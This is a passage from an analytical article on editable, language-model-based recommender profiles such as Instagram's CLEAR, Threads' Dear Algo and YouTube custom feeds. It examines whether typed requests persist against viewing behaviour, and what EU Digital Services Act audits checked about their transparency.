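However, it was less accurate than the conventional recommenders it was built on. Depending on the recommender, ranking quality fell by 3% to 6% for films, 3% to 18% for clothes, and 9% to 32% for music. Öncel and colleagues describe this as no significant deterioration, which is fair for films but hard to accept for music, where a paragraph apparently leaves out much of what a listening history contains.

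A system can use both the text and the history. When Fazelnia and colleagues predicted which tracks people would play, listening behavior alone scored 0.956 on a scale where 1 means that the right track always comes first. The text profile alone scored 0.937, and the two together scored 0.962. The combination improved on behavior alone for only about 30% of users. Still, the text was specific to each person. When a language model tried to pick out a track a person would later play, that person's own profile helped, but someone else's made its choices worse than no profile at all.

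If accuracy means predicting what a person watches next, some loss of accuracy after an edit is unavoidable. A system that follows a request for documentaries will look inaccurate if the person then watches a prank video. Zhou and colleagues tried to allow for this by checking only whether the film the person watched next kept its place among similar films. If someone asks for more mysteries and next watches a mystery, for example, the check compares that film with other mysteries. In such cases the film fell by 3.4 places out of 50 on average, and in the other cases it moved by one place or less. They conclude that edits largely preserve the system's information about a person's taste. But the film's average position before the edit was about 20th out of 50, and a random ranking would put it between 25th and 26th on average, so the system had little of that information to lose.

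### How Instagram carries out an edit

These tests used stored ratings, listening records and artificial queries. Guo and colleagues report measurements from a live feed in their account of CLEAR, the system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm" page.

In CLEAR, the user's edits take precedence over inferred interests. If a user deletes "pranks" and then watches twenty prank videos, the language model may well infer that interest again, but the stored deletion still applies. The system also records whether each edit was an addition or a removal, so retrieval doesn't rely on an embedding to capture the meaning of "not". Meta applies the same safety checks to typed interests as to inferred ones, and the page shows an error message if a typed interest fails.

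However, when Instagram extended these controls to its main feed in June 2026, people still couldn't use them to see more posts from accounts they follow, according to *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026).

CLEAR prepares candidates for older interests in advance. For a new interest, such as "long history videos", it can search by phrase and map position when the user opens the feed. A small model then removes off-topic candidates, and the boosts and reserved positions described earlier help the rest reach the top of the feed.

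Promoting every match would soon fill the feed with documentaries, so for each interest CLEAR counts the matching videos the user has recently seen, including those the ordinary recommender supplied by itself. The count shrinks over time. Suppose each history video adds 1 and the count halves every day. A user who saw eight on Monday would have a count of 4 on Tuesday and 2 on Wednesday if no more appeared. The real rate of decline isn't public. The higher the count, the less CLEAR promotes further matches. When the count is low enough, CLEAR can search for new matches. In a six-day experiment, counting in real time and adjusting the limits led to a 15.4% reduction in Meta's measure of days on which one interest flooded the feed, compared with an older system that counted once a day.

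The design also relies on the ordinary recommender learning from the videos that CLEAR brings in. Guo and colleagues describe a cycle with four stages:

1. Import: CLEAR finds history videos, because the recommender has little evidence that this user wants them.
2. Teach: The user watches, likes or skips them, and these responses enter the ordinary viewing history.
3. Harvest: If the recommender starts to suggest history videos itself, CLEAR counts them and needs to import fewer.
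4. Re-teach: If they become rare again, CLEAR resumes importing.

The third stage depends on how the user responds. If someone skips every documentary, the recommender learns that they don't want documentaries, despite their request, and CLEAR has to keep importing them. CLEAR does this for older interests only if they have a minimum level of recent views. Meta's experiments tested individual parts of this cycle, but they do not show how often the recommender learns a declared interest and continues to supply it.

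### What Meta's measurements show

Meta built the system, chose the measures and ran the tests, and outside researchers can't repeat the tests. Many of the comparisons are randomized experiments on real users, so they are good evidence that particular components have an effect, but the choice of measures needs more scrutiny.

Guo and colleagues first checked whether the displayed interests were right. In 7,261 ratings, 393 users called about 88.5% of their displayed interests accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29% had been passing interests. The accuracy figure is high partly because Meta left out doubtful interests. When Meta required three supporting events instead of none, the profiles agreed more closely with a reference list written by a language model, but the share of the list they included fell from 46.2%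 to 28.7%. An accurate page may therefore be far from complete, and its accuracy doesn't show that editing it will change the feed.

Meta measured how often a newly declared interest was followed by at least one matching video later the same day. The average was 79.6% among people who went on to watch more than ten videos. This is an easy test to pass because one matching video is enough, even if all the others are unrelated. The system being tested also determines which videos count as matches. A separate AI model that examined the videos directly classified 87.2% of matched views as on topic.

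Some of these videos would have appeared without any request. To find out how many depended on the edit, Meta randomly assigned users to versions of the system with more and more parts removed:

| Part removed, in order | Loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Ranking boosts for added interests | 8.7 points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Filters and suppression | No measurable loss |
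| Dedicated search for candidates | 13.7 points |
| **All parts** | **33.5 points** |

Written requests clearly affect what Instagram shows. The dedicated search for candidates contributed most, but the figure for each component depends on the order in which Meta removed them. Removing the ranking boosts had little effect, partly because the reserved positions could still bring a matching video to the top. If Meta had removed the search first, that step might have caused a larger loss, because the boosts would have had fewer videos to promote. When Meta counted only the first 16 videos a user saw, the boosts, reserved positions and search each contributed 12 to 13 points.

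Guo and colleagues do not give the delivery rate with all parts removed, but say it was still substantial. Subtracting 33.5 points from 79.6% gives a rough estimate of 46%, rough because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of delivery. If the estimate is about right, more than half of the successes would have happened without those parts, probably because many people ask for things the recommender already shows them. The rate could be much lower than average for requests that contradict someone's viewing, like the one in the history-and-pranks example.

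The size of the effect on the whole feed is harder to judge. For 82.6% of users with a declared interest, at least 5% of recommendations matched one. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that declared interests have more than a token presence. But a user at the threshold would get only five matching videos in every 100, and the other 95 could be much the same as before. The threshold also covers all of a user's declared interests together, so someone who has typed in five topics might see only one video on each in that 100.

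Since 5% is a minimum, many users may be far above it, and the average isn't public. The matching videos also include those the ordinary recommender would have shown anyway. We therefore can't use the figure to determine how much of the feed the written text controls. But a feed can meet Meta's standard while behavior determines nearly all of it, and 17.4% of these users didn't reach 5%.

A separate experiment tested requests to see less of something. Meta's existing filter removes videos in clusters linked to the unwanted interest, so someone who asks for fewer pranks can still see one from another cluster. The experiment added a second step that lowers the rank of similar videos. Compared with the filter alone, this reduced the share of suppressed interests that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day, 21.8% after 7 days, 15.3% after 14 days and 24.0% after 28 days. Without the underlying rates,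 we can't tell how often people still saw what they had asked not to see. If half of the suppressed interests reappeared with the filter alone, a 24% reduction would still leave 38%. The experiment also had no group without a filter, so it doesn't measure the full effect of a request for less.

Users had mixed reactions to the videos they had asked for. They liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched a declared interest, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. The ratio of positive to negative taps on the feed's controls was also higher for matching videos, at 6.44 compared with 2.95. But users were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip a matching video within three seconds, and they spent 10% less time on each.

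We would expect this pattern if people typed in interests they approved of but found less absorbing than their usual videos. It could also mean that CLEAR recommended weaker videos for new interests because it had less information about what the user would enjoy, or that the matching videos were shorter. The comparison wasn't randomized, so it can't separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, the extra likes and shorter viewing times both go into the history that the ordinary recommender learns from.

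## Whether the change lasts once behavior feeds back

A request can change a feed within minutes but have little effect a month later, because the system keeps learning from how the user responds to what it shows. Meta writes in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* that its models and their inputs "change frequently as the system learns". A request therefore has a direct effect, which lasts as long as the platform applies the request, and an indirect effect through the behavior it leads to.

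Drift is the gradual movement of a feed away from a stated preference as behavior keeps updating the system. Suppose a user types "more long history videos, fewer pranks", and over the next week a third of the feed is about history. Five weeks later, most of the feed is pranks again. This is drift if the user still wants what they asked for, but if they have lost interest in history, the feed reflects their new preference. The viewing record might look the same in both cases.

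### How long requests last on Threads, YouTube and Facebook

When Meta launched Dear Algo on Threads in February 2026, each request changed a user's feed for three days. Users typed "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they wanted to see more or less of. Meta's examples were temporary wishes, such as more posts during a live basketball game or fewer about a TV show the user hadn't caught up on. People could also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed.

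In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, head of Threads, called the three-day limit provisional. He also expected some requests to have a lasting effect, because engaging with many of the requested posts should "teach the main algo" to keep showing them. This indirect effect is therefore part of the design, but Hayes gave no figures for how much engagement it takes or how often it happens.

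In June 2026, Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026) introduced Your Algo, which lets people make requests privately and choose whether they last one, three or seven days. Dear Algo remains available. Keeping a topic in the feed through direct requests alone would mean renewing a three-day request about 120 times a year, or a seven-day request 52 times.

On YouTube, a user can have one custom feed at a time, based on a prompt such as YouTube's example of a request for guided meditations under ten minutes to unwind after work. The prompt expires after 30 days of inactivity, so a person who keeps using the feed doesn't have to renew it, but they have to choose the feed over Home each time. Videos watched in the custom feed go into the standard watch history that Home uses. YouTube doesn't say whether viewing on Home also changes the custom feed.

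Facebook introduced typed requests for both the main feed and Reels on October 13, 2026. According to Hutchinson, Facebook said the system would respond to changes immediately. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for brands, adds that language models interpret the requests alongside viewing and engagement signals, and that Meta has not published a formula for weighting them. An immediate response is little evidence that a change will last, and it remains unclear whether a request typed on Facebook expires.

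### A model of the loop

A small model with invented numbers can show how much depends on the user's response. History starts at 5% of the feed, which is also the system's estimate, based on behavior, of how much history to show. A request adds 25 percentage points for three days. Each day, the estimate moves a fifth of the way toward history's share of the user's engagement:

share shown = estimate + boost

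next estimate = estimate + 0.2 × (r × share shown − estimate)

Here r is history's share of engagement divided by its share of the feed. When r is 1, the two shares are equal. When r is 0.3, a feed that is 30% history gets 9% of its engagement from history.

On the first day, history makes up 30% of the feed. If r is 1, the estimate rises from 5% to 10%, so the second day's feed is 35% history. The estimate reaches 15% after the second day and 20% after the third. When the request expires, history makes up 20% of the feed, four times its original share, and stays there as long as r remains 1.

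If r is 0.3, the estimate rises only to 5.8% after the first day and about 7% after the third. It then loses 14% of its value each day and falls below the original 5% within three days. The two users' feeds look fairly similar while the request is active, with history at 40% and 31% on the third day, but differ greatly once the boost ends.

The three lengths that Threads offers would leave history with these shares of the feed:

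| Length of request | Share at expiry, r = 1 | Share at expiry, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 10% | 5.8% |
| Three days | 20% | 7.1% |
| Seven days | 40% | 8.7% |

A longer request helps the first user far more than the second. The speed of learning also matters. If the estimate moved only a twentieth of the way each day, a three-day request would leave the first user with less than 9% history.

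A request with no expiry date can keep the feed changed even if the system learns little from it. With r at 0.3 and a permanent boost of 25 points, history settles at about 36% of the feed, but only 11 of those points come from the behavioral estimate. If the user withdrew the request, history would fall below 5% within a week. An interest typed into Instagram could persist this way, because it keeps its precedence until the user changes it. With r at 1, a permanent boost would instead raise history's share by five points a day until it filled the feed on day 15, unless the platform set a limit.

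Another difficulty with requests for less is that the system can't learn about the content it filters out. Suppose pranks make up 40% of a feed and a request hides them all for three days. If the system treats the lack of engagement as a lack of interest, its estimate for pranks falls to about 20%. But the user had no pranks to watch, so the lack of engagement isn't evidence that their taste has changed. If r for pranks is 1.5 when they return, pranks are back at 40% a week later. A system that didn't update its estimate during the three days would bring them back at 40% immediately.

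Real systems don't store one number per topic, and they also show videos for reasons the model leaves out, such as general popularity. Without those other reasons, any topic with r below 1 would eventually disappear. The value of r also depends on which actions the platform counts. For declared interests on Instagram, r is roughly 0.9 for time spent and nearly 1.2 for likes, based on Guo and colleagues' figures. In the model, after the request expires, the topic slowly shrinks if the platform counts time spent and keeps growing if it counts likes. The same user could therefore cause drift on a platform that ranks by watch time but not on one that ranks by likes.

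### What happened with feedback buttons

Platforms dealt with the same problem before they accepted typed requests. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons for posts, which the company later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". When similar buttons came to Reels, Social Media Today quoted Meta as saying that a tap would "temporarily" raise or lower the ranking score of that reel and others like it. Dear Algo takes a typed request instead of a tap, but its effect is also temporary, lasting three days.

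Other controls are meant to have a more lasting effect. Meta tells Facebook users that hiding a post will train its systems to deliver fewer posts like it. However, everything the user watches afterward also affects recommendations and may outweigh a single tap, and the user can't easily see whether the tap made a difference.

Earlier research suggests that such buttons may have little effect and that people seldom use them. On the first point, *Compass* cites Ricks and McCrosky's 2022 report for the Mozilla Foundation, *Does This Button Work?*, as evidence that negative feedback has limited impact on YouTube. On the second, it cites work by Cunningham and colleagues on ranking signals other than engagement, and describes feed controls as significantly underused. Even people who are keen to set up their feeds gradually forget to maintain the settings, and on platforms that support custom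 feeds, only a small fraction of users ever build one.

These two problems can reinforce each other, since people have little reason to keep pressing a button that seems to do nothing. Typed requests also require the user to notice that a feed has changed and respond. Someone absorbed in a series of prank videos is unlikely to stop and renew a request for fewer of them.

### Compass and the work of renewing a request

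*Compass* tests whether software can take over that work. The system is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users name a topic and mark it "See More" or "Avoid". Compass expands the topic into a list of the kinds of videos it covers, then asks users about doubtful cases while they watch. It also suggests new preferences based on what they watch, like or dislike.

Compass checks what share of videos in the past 48 hours matched each "See More" preference. When that share falls below 6%, it searches YouTube for suitable videos, then plays and likes some of them in a background tab. If the feed is slow to respond, Compass inserts a matching video when the user swipes to the next one.

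The researchers recruited 15 people through personal connections and word of mouth, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They assigned participants alternately to Compass (eight people) or a simpler version (seven). Over ten days, participants did up to five half-hour sessions, and the researchers asked them not to use the same YouTube account at other times.

People in the comparison group could also write preferences. Their simpler version ran one simulation when they created a "See More" preference and hid videos that matched an "Avoid" preference. They had to open a separate page and press a button to run another simulation. The table gives averages per person.

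| Measure | Compass | Comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched videos that matched "See More" | 49.3% | 20.3% | 0.009 |
| Watch time on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% | 0.001 |
| Watched videos that matched "Avoid" | 6.5% | 19.0% | 0.082 |
| Watch time on those videos | 6.9% | 16.7% | 0.165 |
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Simulations | 21.5 | 5.9 | 0.002 |

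Compass users saw more than twice as much of what they had asked for and spent nearly three times as large a share of their time on it. One participant, whose feed was mostly classic rock and guitar videos, began to see videos about electronic music production after asking for them. Compass users reported significantly more control over their feeds, and the variety of videos did not differ significantly between the groups. The differences for unwanted videos could be due to chance, which isn't surprising because the study had 15 participants and both versions included a filter.

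Compass users made 92 changes to their preferences, but in 76 of them the user marked a video as a good or bad example of a preference, a feature that seems to have been available only in Compass. Without those 76, the average falls from 11.5 changes per person to 2. That is still far more than in the comparison group, where the only change was one person pausing or resuming a preference. One participant in that group forgot the system existed, and the group averaged fewer than two manual requests for a new simulation per person.

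### Drift in the comparison group

In the comparison group, the share of videos matching written preferences rose by about six percentage points per session, even though members did almost nothing to maintain theirs. If behavior pulls feeds away from written preferences, that share should have fallen. In the Compass group, the share started high and stayed nearly level, so Compass had its advantage from the beginning and didn't gain it by preventing a decline. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the comparison group would have caught up around the seventh session, though five sessions are too few to support much of a forecast.

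The watch-time figures help explain why the comparison group's feeds didn't drift. Matching videos made up 20.3% of what its members watched and 21.0% of their watch time, so r was about 1.03, compared with about 1.19 for Compass users. In the model, a topic with either value would keep its share after a request expired. This doesn't explain why the share rose so quickly, but the simulations that ran whenever someone created a preference may have contributed.

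These participants were also easier to satisfy than the history-and-pranks user. Many asked for topics like football, video games and comedy, which people tend to both enjoy and approve of. They knew they were testing a tool, and they used it for a few half-hour sessions rather than at the end of every tiring day. The study therefore can't show whether a feed drifts when someone asks for long documentaries but keeps watching prank videos to the end.

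### What Compass confounds

Compass made written requests affect recommendations partly by turning them into behavior. When someone asked for electronic music, the background tab simulated a person watching and liking it, which altered the viewing record YouTube used. The result shows that simulated behavior can make a feed reflect a written preference. Because Compass had altered the record, the result does not show that YouTube would prioritize the preference over contrary behavior.

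The inserted videos also complicate the result because they bypass the recommender. If a participant watched one, it could count toward the 49.3% even if the recommender had not adapted. The researchers recorded 107 insertions over 36 sessions, or about three per session. Three would be 5% of the total if people watched 60 videos in half an hour, or 10% if they watched 30. Insertions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the 29-point difference, though the paper doesn't report the share with them removed.

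Compass also differed from the comparison version in running more simulations, reminding people of their preferences, asking about individual videos and suggesting new topics. A third group with continuous simulation but no reminders would show how much the reminders contributed, and a fourth with reminders but no extra simulation would show how much the extra simulation contributed.

The suggestions could raise the score without changing the feed. If someone often watches cooking videos and accepts a suggestion to see more of them, videos that were already in the feed start to count as matches. Compass users added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed. Some of these were probably "Avoid" preferences, so the effect may be small, but it could help explain why the Compass feeds matched so well from the start.

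For both groups, an automatic classifier compared a description of each video with the participant's written preferences and counted a match when the two were similar enough. It had an F1 score of 0.675 on 408 pairs of preferences and videos that participants had labeled, where 1 would mean it found every relevant video and flagged no others. Compass used a similar method to decide when a topic was running short, so its target was close to what the researchers later measured. A video that both methods wrongly counted as a match would have raised Compass's score without pleasing the user.

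Participants' impressions don't entirely match the classifier's results. One Compass user said the feed got "dramatically better" by the second or third session, but the measured share of matching videos stayed level across the group. Compass may have become better at interpreting this person's preferences in ways the classifier missed, because the classifier ignored the examples people had marked. Consistent with this, users rejected fewer of Compass's in-feed prompts as the study went on.

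### Testing the features from outside

*Compass* doesn't test the typed requests that platforms now accept. Meta's announcements of the Threads features and YouTube's help page contain no measurements of what happens after a request expires. Outside researchers could measure part of this with test accounts, and *Compass* suggests using simulated engagement to study how recommenders respond over time.

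For Threads, a researcher could give many accounts the same history and have half of them make the same three-day request. In each half, some accounts would then engage with matching posts as often as with other posts, while the rest would skip the matching posts. Counting matching posts on the third day would show the direct effect. Counting them again on the fourth day and a month later would show what the main system had learned. The accounts without a request are needed because a topic can become more common for unrelated reasons, such as a major news event.

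Testing this on YouTube would need a different comparison, since a custom feed doesn't directly add anything to Home. Some accounts could watch history videos in the custom feed, while others watched the same videos after finding them through ordinary search. If Home changed by the same amount for both groups, the prompt would matter only because it led to the viewing. If Home changed more for the custom-feed accounts, YouTube would be using the prompt itself or giving extra weight to videos watched in that feed.

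Researchers can use test accounts to measure how quickly a platform learns from behavior, but not how people behave after making a request, because the researchers decide what each account watches. To estimate r for long history videos, they would have to follow people who had asked for such videos and then used the platform as usual, including on evenings when they would rather watch prank videos.

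## Whether readable text makes a recommender transparent

A user who typed "long history videos" into Instagram a month ago may still find the phrase listed as an interest, next to "pranks", and take the list as an explanation of the feed. Designers of text profiles hope users will read them in roughly this way. Zhou and colleagues write that recommenders built on such profiles are often about as accurate as conventional ones, but that the main intended benefit is still transparency for users. Whether users get that transparency depends on how the text is connected to the ranking, which is hard to see from the page.

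### The argument for readable profiles

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed representing a user with a short piece of text instead of the usual list of numbers. A system would write the text from the person's ratings or viewing, and the person could edit it freely. The system would then make recommendations from the text alone.

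In one invented example, a viewer disliked *The Hangover* and *Saving Private Ryan*, and the system infers that this person dislikes romantic comedies and films about the Second World War. The viewer explains that drunken behavior was the problem, and that refined romantic comedies are fine, as is violence if the cinematography is good enough. A few ratings could hardly have conveyed these distinctions. After the correction, the new recommendations include *Roman Holiday*.

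The argument has four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. People can read the text. This requires them to understand an entry in the same way as the system does.
2. They can therefore check it. This requires them to notice missing interests as well as wrong ones.
3. They can correct it. This requires them to make the effort, and to describe themselves better than the system did.
4. By correcting it, they control the recommendations. This depends on the ranking system, so evidence about readers can't establish it.

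Radlinski and colleagues acknowledge problems with the first three steps. People mean different things by the same word. A longer text can describe more of someone's taste but takes more work to check, and the researchers describe it as an assumption that text takes less effort than numbers. In early document-filtering systems, editing their profiles didn't improve users' results. This may have been because the profiles consisted of keywords, but it shows that being able to edit a profile doesn't guarantee better recommendations.

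For the fourth step, they require the system to personalize "solely" from the text. If it also used viewing history, a user could correct every sentence and still get recommendations based on something the text left out. Even a strict version of this rule would probably need an exception for films a person has already seen, because a short text can't list them all. An earlier system, which Balog and Radlinski helped develop, showed users sentences about their taste but based its recommendations on numerical weights that the sentences didn't include.

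Using only the text prevents other facts about the user from affecting the ranking, but it doesn't ensure that the text affects it. The film recommender that Mamie and van den Bergh tested follows this rule, since the profile is the model's only information about the user. Yet when they replaced a taste for romance in the profile with one for crime, the ranking hardly changed.

### Four properties of a readable profile

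"Transparent" can refer to four different properties of the text:

- **Legible:** the user understands the entry.
- **Accurate:** the entry fits the person.
- **Faithful:** changing the entry changes the recommendations accordingly.
- **Complete:** the text accounts for most of the recommendations.

A user can judge the text's legibility and accuracy by reading it, but cannot establish its faithfulness or completeness that way, because those depend on what the ranking system does with the text.

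Mamie and van den Bergh's recommender shows that a profile can be readable without being faithful. To find out where an edit to the profile lost its effect, they bypassed the text and altered the model's internal representation of the profile. This raised a separate classifier's estimate of the probability that the representation belonged to a crime fan from 6% to 100%, but the average rank of crime films moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330. The researchers point out that their method partly guaranteed the classifier's reversal, but it did not guarantee that the ranking would barely move. Someone who inspected only the representation would have concluded that the system had adopted the new preference.

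The researchers also measured how strongly each word in a profile influenced the predicted rating. A platform could use these measurements to highlight the words that supposedly explain a recommendation. But genre words had only about half as much influence as other words, and "widescreen" ranked first. Eleven of the top 20 words were also in the top 20 for a model with random starting values, so the highlights would have revealed little about what the recommender had learned.

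Unfaithful text is harder to detect when it matches the feed. Suppose a ranker works directly from viewing history, and a language model later writes a profile from the same history. If the profile lists "pranks" and the feed is full of pranks, the entry seems to explain the feed, but the viewing history caused both, and deleting the entry would leave the pranks in place. Instagram's system, by contrast, uses both the listed interests and the viewing history.

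Some readable explanations can't be true. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of TikTok's explanations of why a video appeared. For accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos. A user who comments often would have no reason to doubt that explanation.

A system may also rewrite a request before storing it, as Compass does when it expands a topic. Suppose a system stores "long history videos" as "educational documentaries" but still displays the original words, and the feed fills with films about whales. Deleting the request would remove them, so the displayed text does affect the feed. But changing "long" to "short" might do nothing, because the stored version doesn't mention length. Displaying the stored version would let the user correct it, even if they preferred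 the original wording.

Finally, a written request can be legible, accurate and faithful but control very little of the feed. Suppose "long history videos" reliably brings in three history films, and viewing history supplies the other 17 videos. The user can see the request working, but its text doesn't explain why most of the videos appear.

### Checking a profile against the record and the person

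An entry in an interest profile can match a person's viewing record without describing the person accurately. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, mainly tested the match with the record. Language models received histories of short-video use and listed each user's interests, along with the videos that supported them. An interest passed if the relevant videos included two deliberate positive actions (such as likes), one such action and two long views, or three long views. Too many skips or dislikes disqualified it.

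The researchers sorted the interests into 325 categories so that a model gained nothing by listing two kinds of basketball news separately. The table gives results for four of the eleven models. The second column is roughly the share of a model's categories that passed. The third column takes all the categories that at least one model found and supported, and gives the share of these that each model found.

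| Model | Categories that passed | Available categories found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.0% | 49.1% |

Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that missing interests, rather than invented ones, are the main problem. The figure for missing interests was higher than for invented ones in every model, but for Claude 4.6 the difference was less than a percentage point, and half of its categories failed. Nearly all the failed interests had too few likes or similar actions behind them, so some may have been real rather than invented.

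The models also differed in which categories they found. In a comparison of seven models, only 1.3% of the supported categories were found by all seven, while 41.4% were found by just one. Two people with identical histories could therefore see quite different profiles if different models wrote them. The histories in the comparison were synthetic, each drawn from the pooled activity of at least ten people with similar interests, so the models might differ less on one person's more coherent record.

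The researchers compared the predicted interests with a survey in which 593 real users reported their own. Depending on the model, between 43% and 62% of the predictions matched. The benchmark and the survey ranked eight models similarly, with a correlation of 0.67, which falls just short of statistical significance with so few models. This correlation measures agreement about which models are better, not the accuracy of a typical profile.

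Guo and colleagues reported a much higher accuracy rating for Instagram, 88.5%, probably in part because Meta leaves out doubtful interests. People also find it easier to agree with an interest on a list than to think of it unprompted, so a survey that asks them to name their interests without a list will tend to produce fewer matches.

Fostiropoulos and colleagues tested whether an interest is faithful to the viewing record. They compared this to "faithfulness" in research on explaining AI systems, but they didn't test whether the interest affects recommendations, which they call a separate problem.

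In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 employees of the music streaming service Deezer to rate paragraph-long descriptions of musical taste. Each rated 17 in random order, 12 based on their own listening and five on other people's. They generally rated their own higher, so the descriptions did contain something personal. The ratings depended more on which language model wrote the description than on whether it drew on a month of listening or a year. One participant rated three models' descriptions of the same tracks 4, 7 and 4 out of 7.

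Participants' comments show why being able to read a description doesn't always let people check it. One participant couldn't judge statements about the countries that artists came from, because they didn't know where all of their favorites were from. Others found tracks that didn't exist, more often in longer descriptions. One noticed that reggae was missing, and another noticed the absence of genres they loved but seldom played, mainly because they didn't know how to find good tracks. An editable profile could be especially useful to this last listener, because their listening record contains little evidence of their interest in those genres.

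The researchers then used the descriptions to recommend music. Descriptions that people rated highly produced only slightly better recommendations, and for one of the three models, ratings had no clear relationship to recommendation quality. Sguerra and colleagues suggest writing one profile for users to read and another for the recommender to use. This might improve both, but the displayed profile would by design be unfaithful to the one the recommender uses, unless the system applied users' corrections to both. The study tested whether people recognize themselves in a profile, but because participants didn't edit the profiles, it doesn't show whether they could improve them.

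### Removing the text and ranking again

Anyone with access to the recommender can test faithfulness and completeness together. They generate a feed, remove the text, generate the feed again with everything else unchanged, and count how many of the original videos disappear. If 3 of 20 videos change, and they change as a user would expect from the text, the text is faithful but accounts for only 15% of the feed.

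The tester has to remove the text from retrieval as well as ranking. Otherwise, the history films that the request brought into the candidate pool would still be there, and some would keep their places. Counting the videos that disappear when the text is removed is more useful than comparing positions. If the request adds one documentary at the top and pushes every other video down by one, removing it changes all 20 positions, but only one video disappears.

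Feeds can also differ between two runs by chance. If two of the 20 videos usually change when the tester removes nothing, a change of three after removing text is weak evidence that the text matters. The tester needs to repeat both comparisons for many users. They should also check which videos changed. Removing "fewer pranks" should let prank videos back in. If it only replaces one cooking video with another, the text has an effect, but not the one the user would expect.

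A harder problem arises when the text and the viewing history support the same video. Removing either one might leave the video in place because the other is enough to keep it there. Removing each signal separately and then both together makes this visible, as in these invented results for a feed of 20:

| Removed | Videos that disappear | Share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3 | 15% |
| Viewing history | 11 | 55% |
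| Both | 16 | 80% |

Removing each signal separately drops a total of 14 videos from the feed, but removing both together drops 16. Either signal alone would have kept the two extra videos. The remaining four videos don't depend on either signal and might be there because they are popular. The text alone accounts for 15% of this feed, and either signal could account for another 10%, so the text is far from a complete explanation of the feed even if the shared videos are counted.

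The test measures only the direct effect of the text. In the earlier model of a three-day request, the user's history could keep the requested topic's share of the feed higher after the request expired. Removing the request then would change nothing, even though the request had caused the increase. To include this indirect effect, a platform would have to randomly prevent some users from making the request and compare them with similar users who made it.

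Meta has run something close to a removal test on Instagram by switching off the parts of the system that carry out edits. But it measured whether at least one matching video arrived, not how many of the videos changed. Users can try a crude version by deleting an entry and refreshing the feed, but they can't hold everything else constant, so they may mistake ordinary variation for an effect.

### Why feeling in control is weak evidence

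Asking users instead whether a control works may mislead a platform, because people can feel in control of a setting that does nothing. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues tested a slider that supposedly adjusted the popularity of posts in a Twitter feed but actually shuffled them at random. Satisfaction was still about one point higher on a seven-point scale than with no slider, and participants readily found reasons why posts that contradicted the setting fitted it.

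A later experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a feed of tweets for a minute. Some had a working popularity slider, some had one that shuffled the posts, and others had a trivial button or no control. The largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up with 123 people who used their own Twitter feeds also found only small differences.

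Hsu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the discrepancy. Participants in the 2018 study saw only ten posts at a time, so even a random slider gave them something new to read. In the 2025 study people could scroll instead, and fewer than a third of those who had a slider used it. Other research suggests that false reassurance is less common than psychologists once thought. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually made them more likely to get it.

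Even so, users' sense of control did not differ clearly between the working slider and the fake one. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, a factor of 1.5. The factor for the working slider was 1.3, and the margins of error overlapped heavily. These sliders changed the feed immediately, which should have made a fake one relatively easy to spot. A typed request that takes effect over several days gives the user less evidence of whether it worked. Researchers who ask people whether they feel in control of a text profile should therefore include a group whose edits have no effect, and tell participants about this afterward.

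### What European law requires and what auditors checked

The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms describe their recommenders. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that Article 27 applies to online platforms in general, not just the largest ones. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, platforms must set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the "main parameters" of their recommenders and any options users have to change or influence them. The description must explain why the system suggests certain information, and include the most significant criteria and their relative importance.

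If a platform offers several options, Article 27 also requires a directly and easily accessible control that lets users choose among them and change their choice at any time. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

Article 27 mainly addresses two of the four properties, legibility and completeness. It requires plain language, which helps make the description legible, and a list of the most significant criteria, which makes it partly complete. But the description covers the system as a whole, so it can be the same for every user. If a platform told everyone that viewing history usually counts more than typed requests, the user in the example would still not know whether their own request affects three videos in 20 or none. Article 27 also sets no minimum for how much an option must change the feed.

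The largest platforms also have to undergo independent audits every year. Solarova and colleagues examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024, and found that the auditors had checked the same requirement in different ways:

| Platform | What the auditors did about user options | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | The options influenced the main parameters |
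| Facebook and Instagram | Looked for the control in the interface | It was available and easily accessible |
| TikTok | Tried to assess the effect over the whole audit period | They couldn't obtain enough evidence |

Only the YouTube method tests faithfulness, and the published report omits the size of the change. The auditors could have reached the same conclusion if only one video in 20 had been different. A slider that did nothing would pass the check on Facebook and Instagram, as long as users could find it. None of the auditors compared users' influence with that of everything else the systems use, so the reports contain no evidence about completeness.

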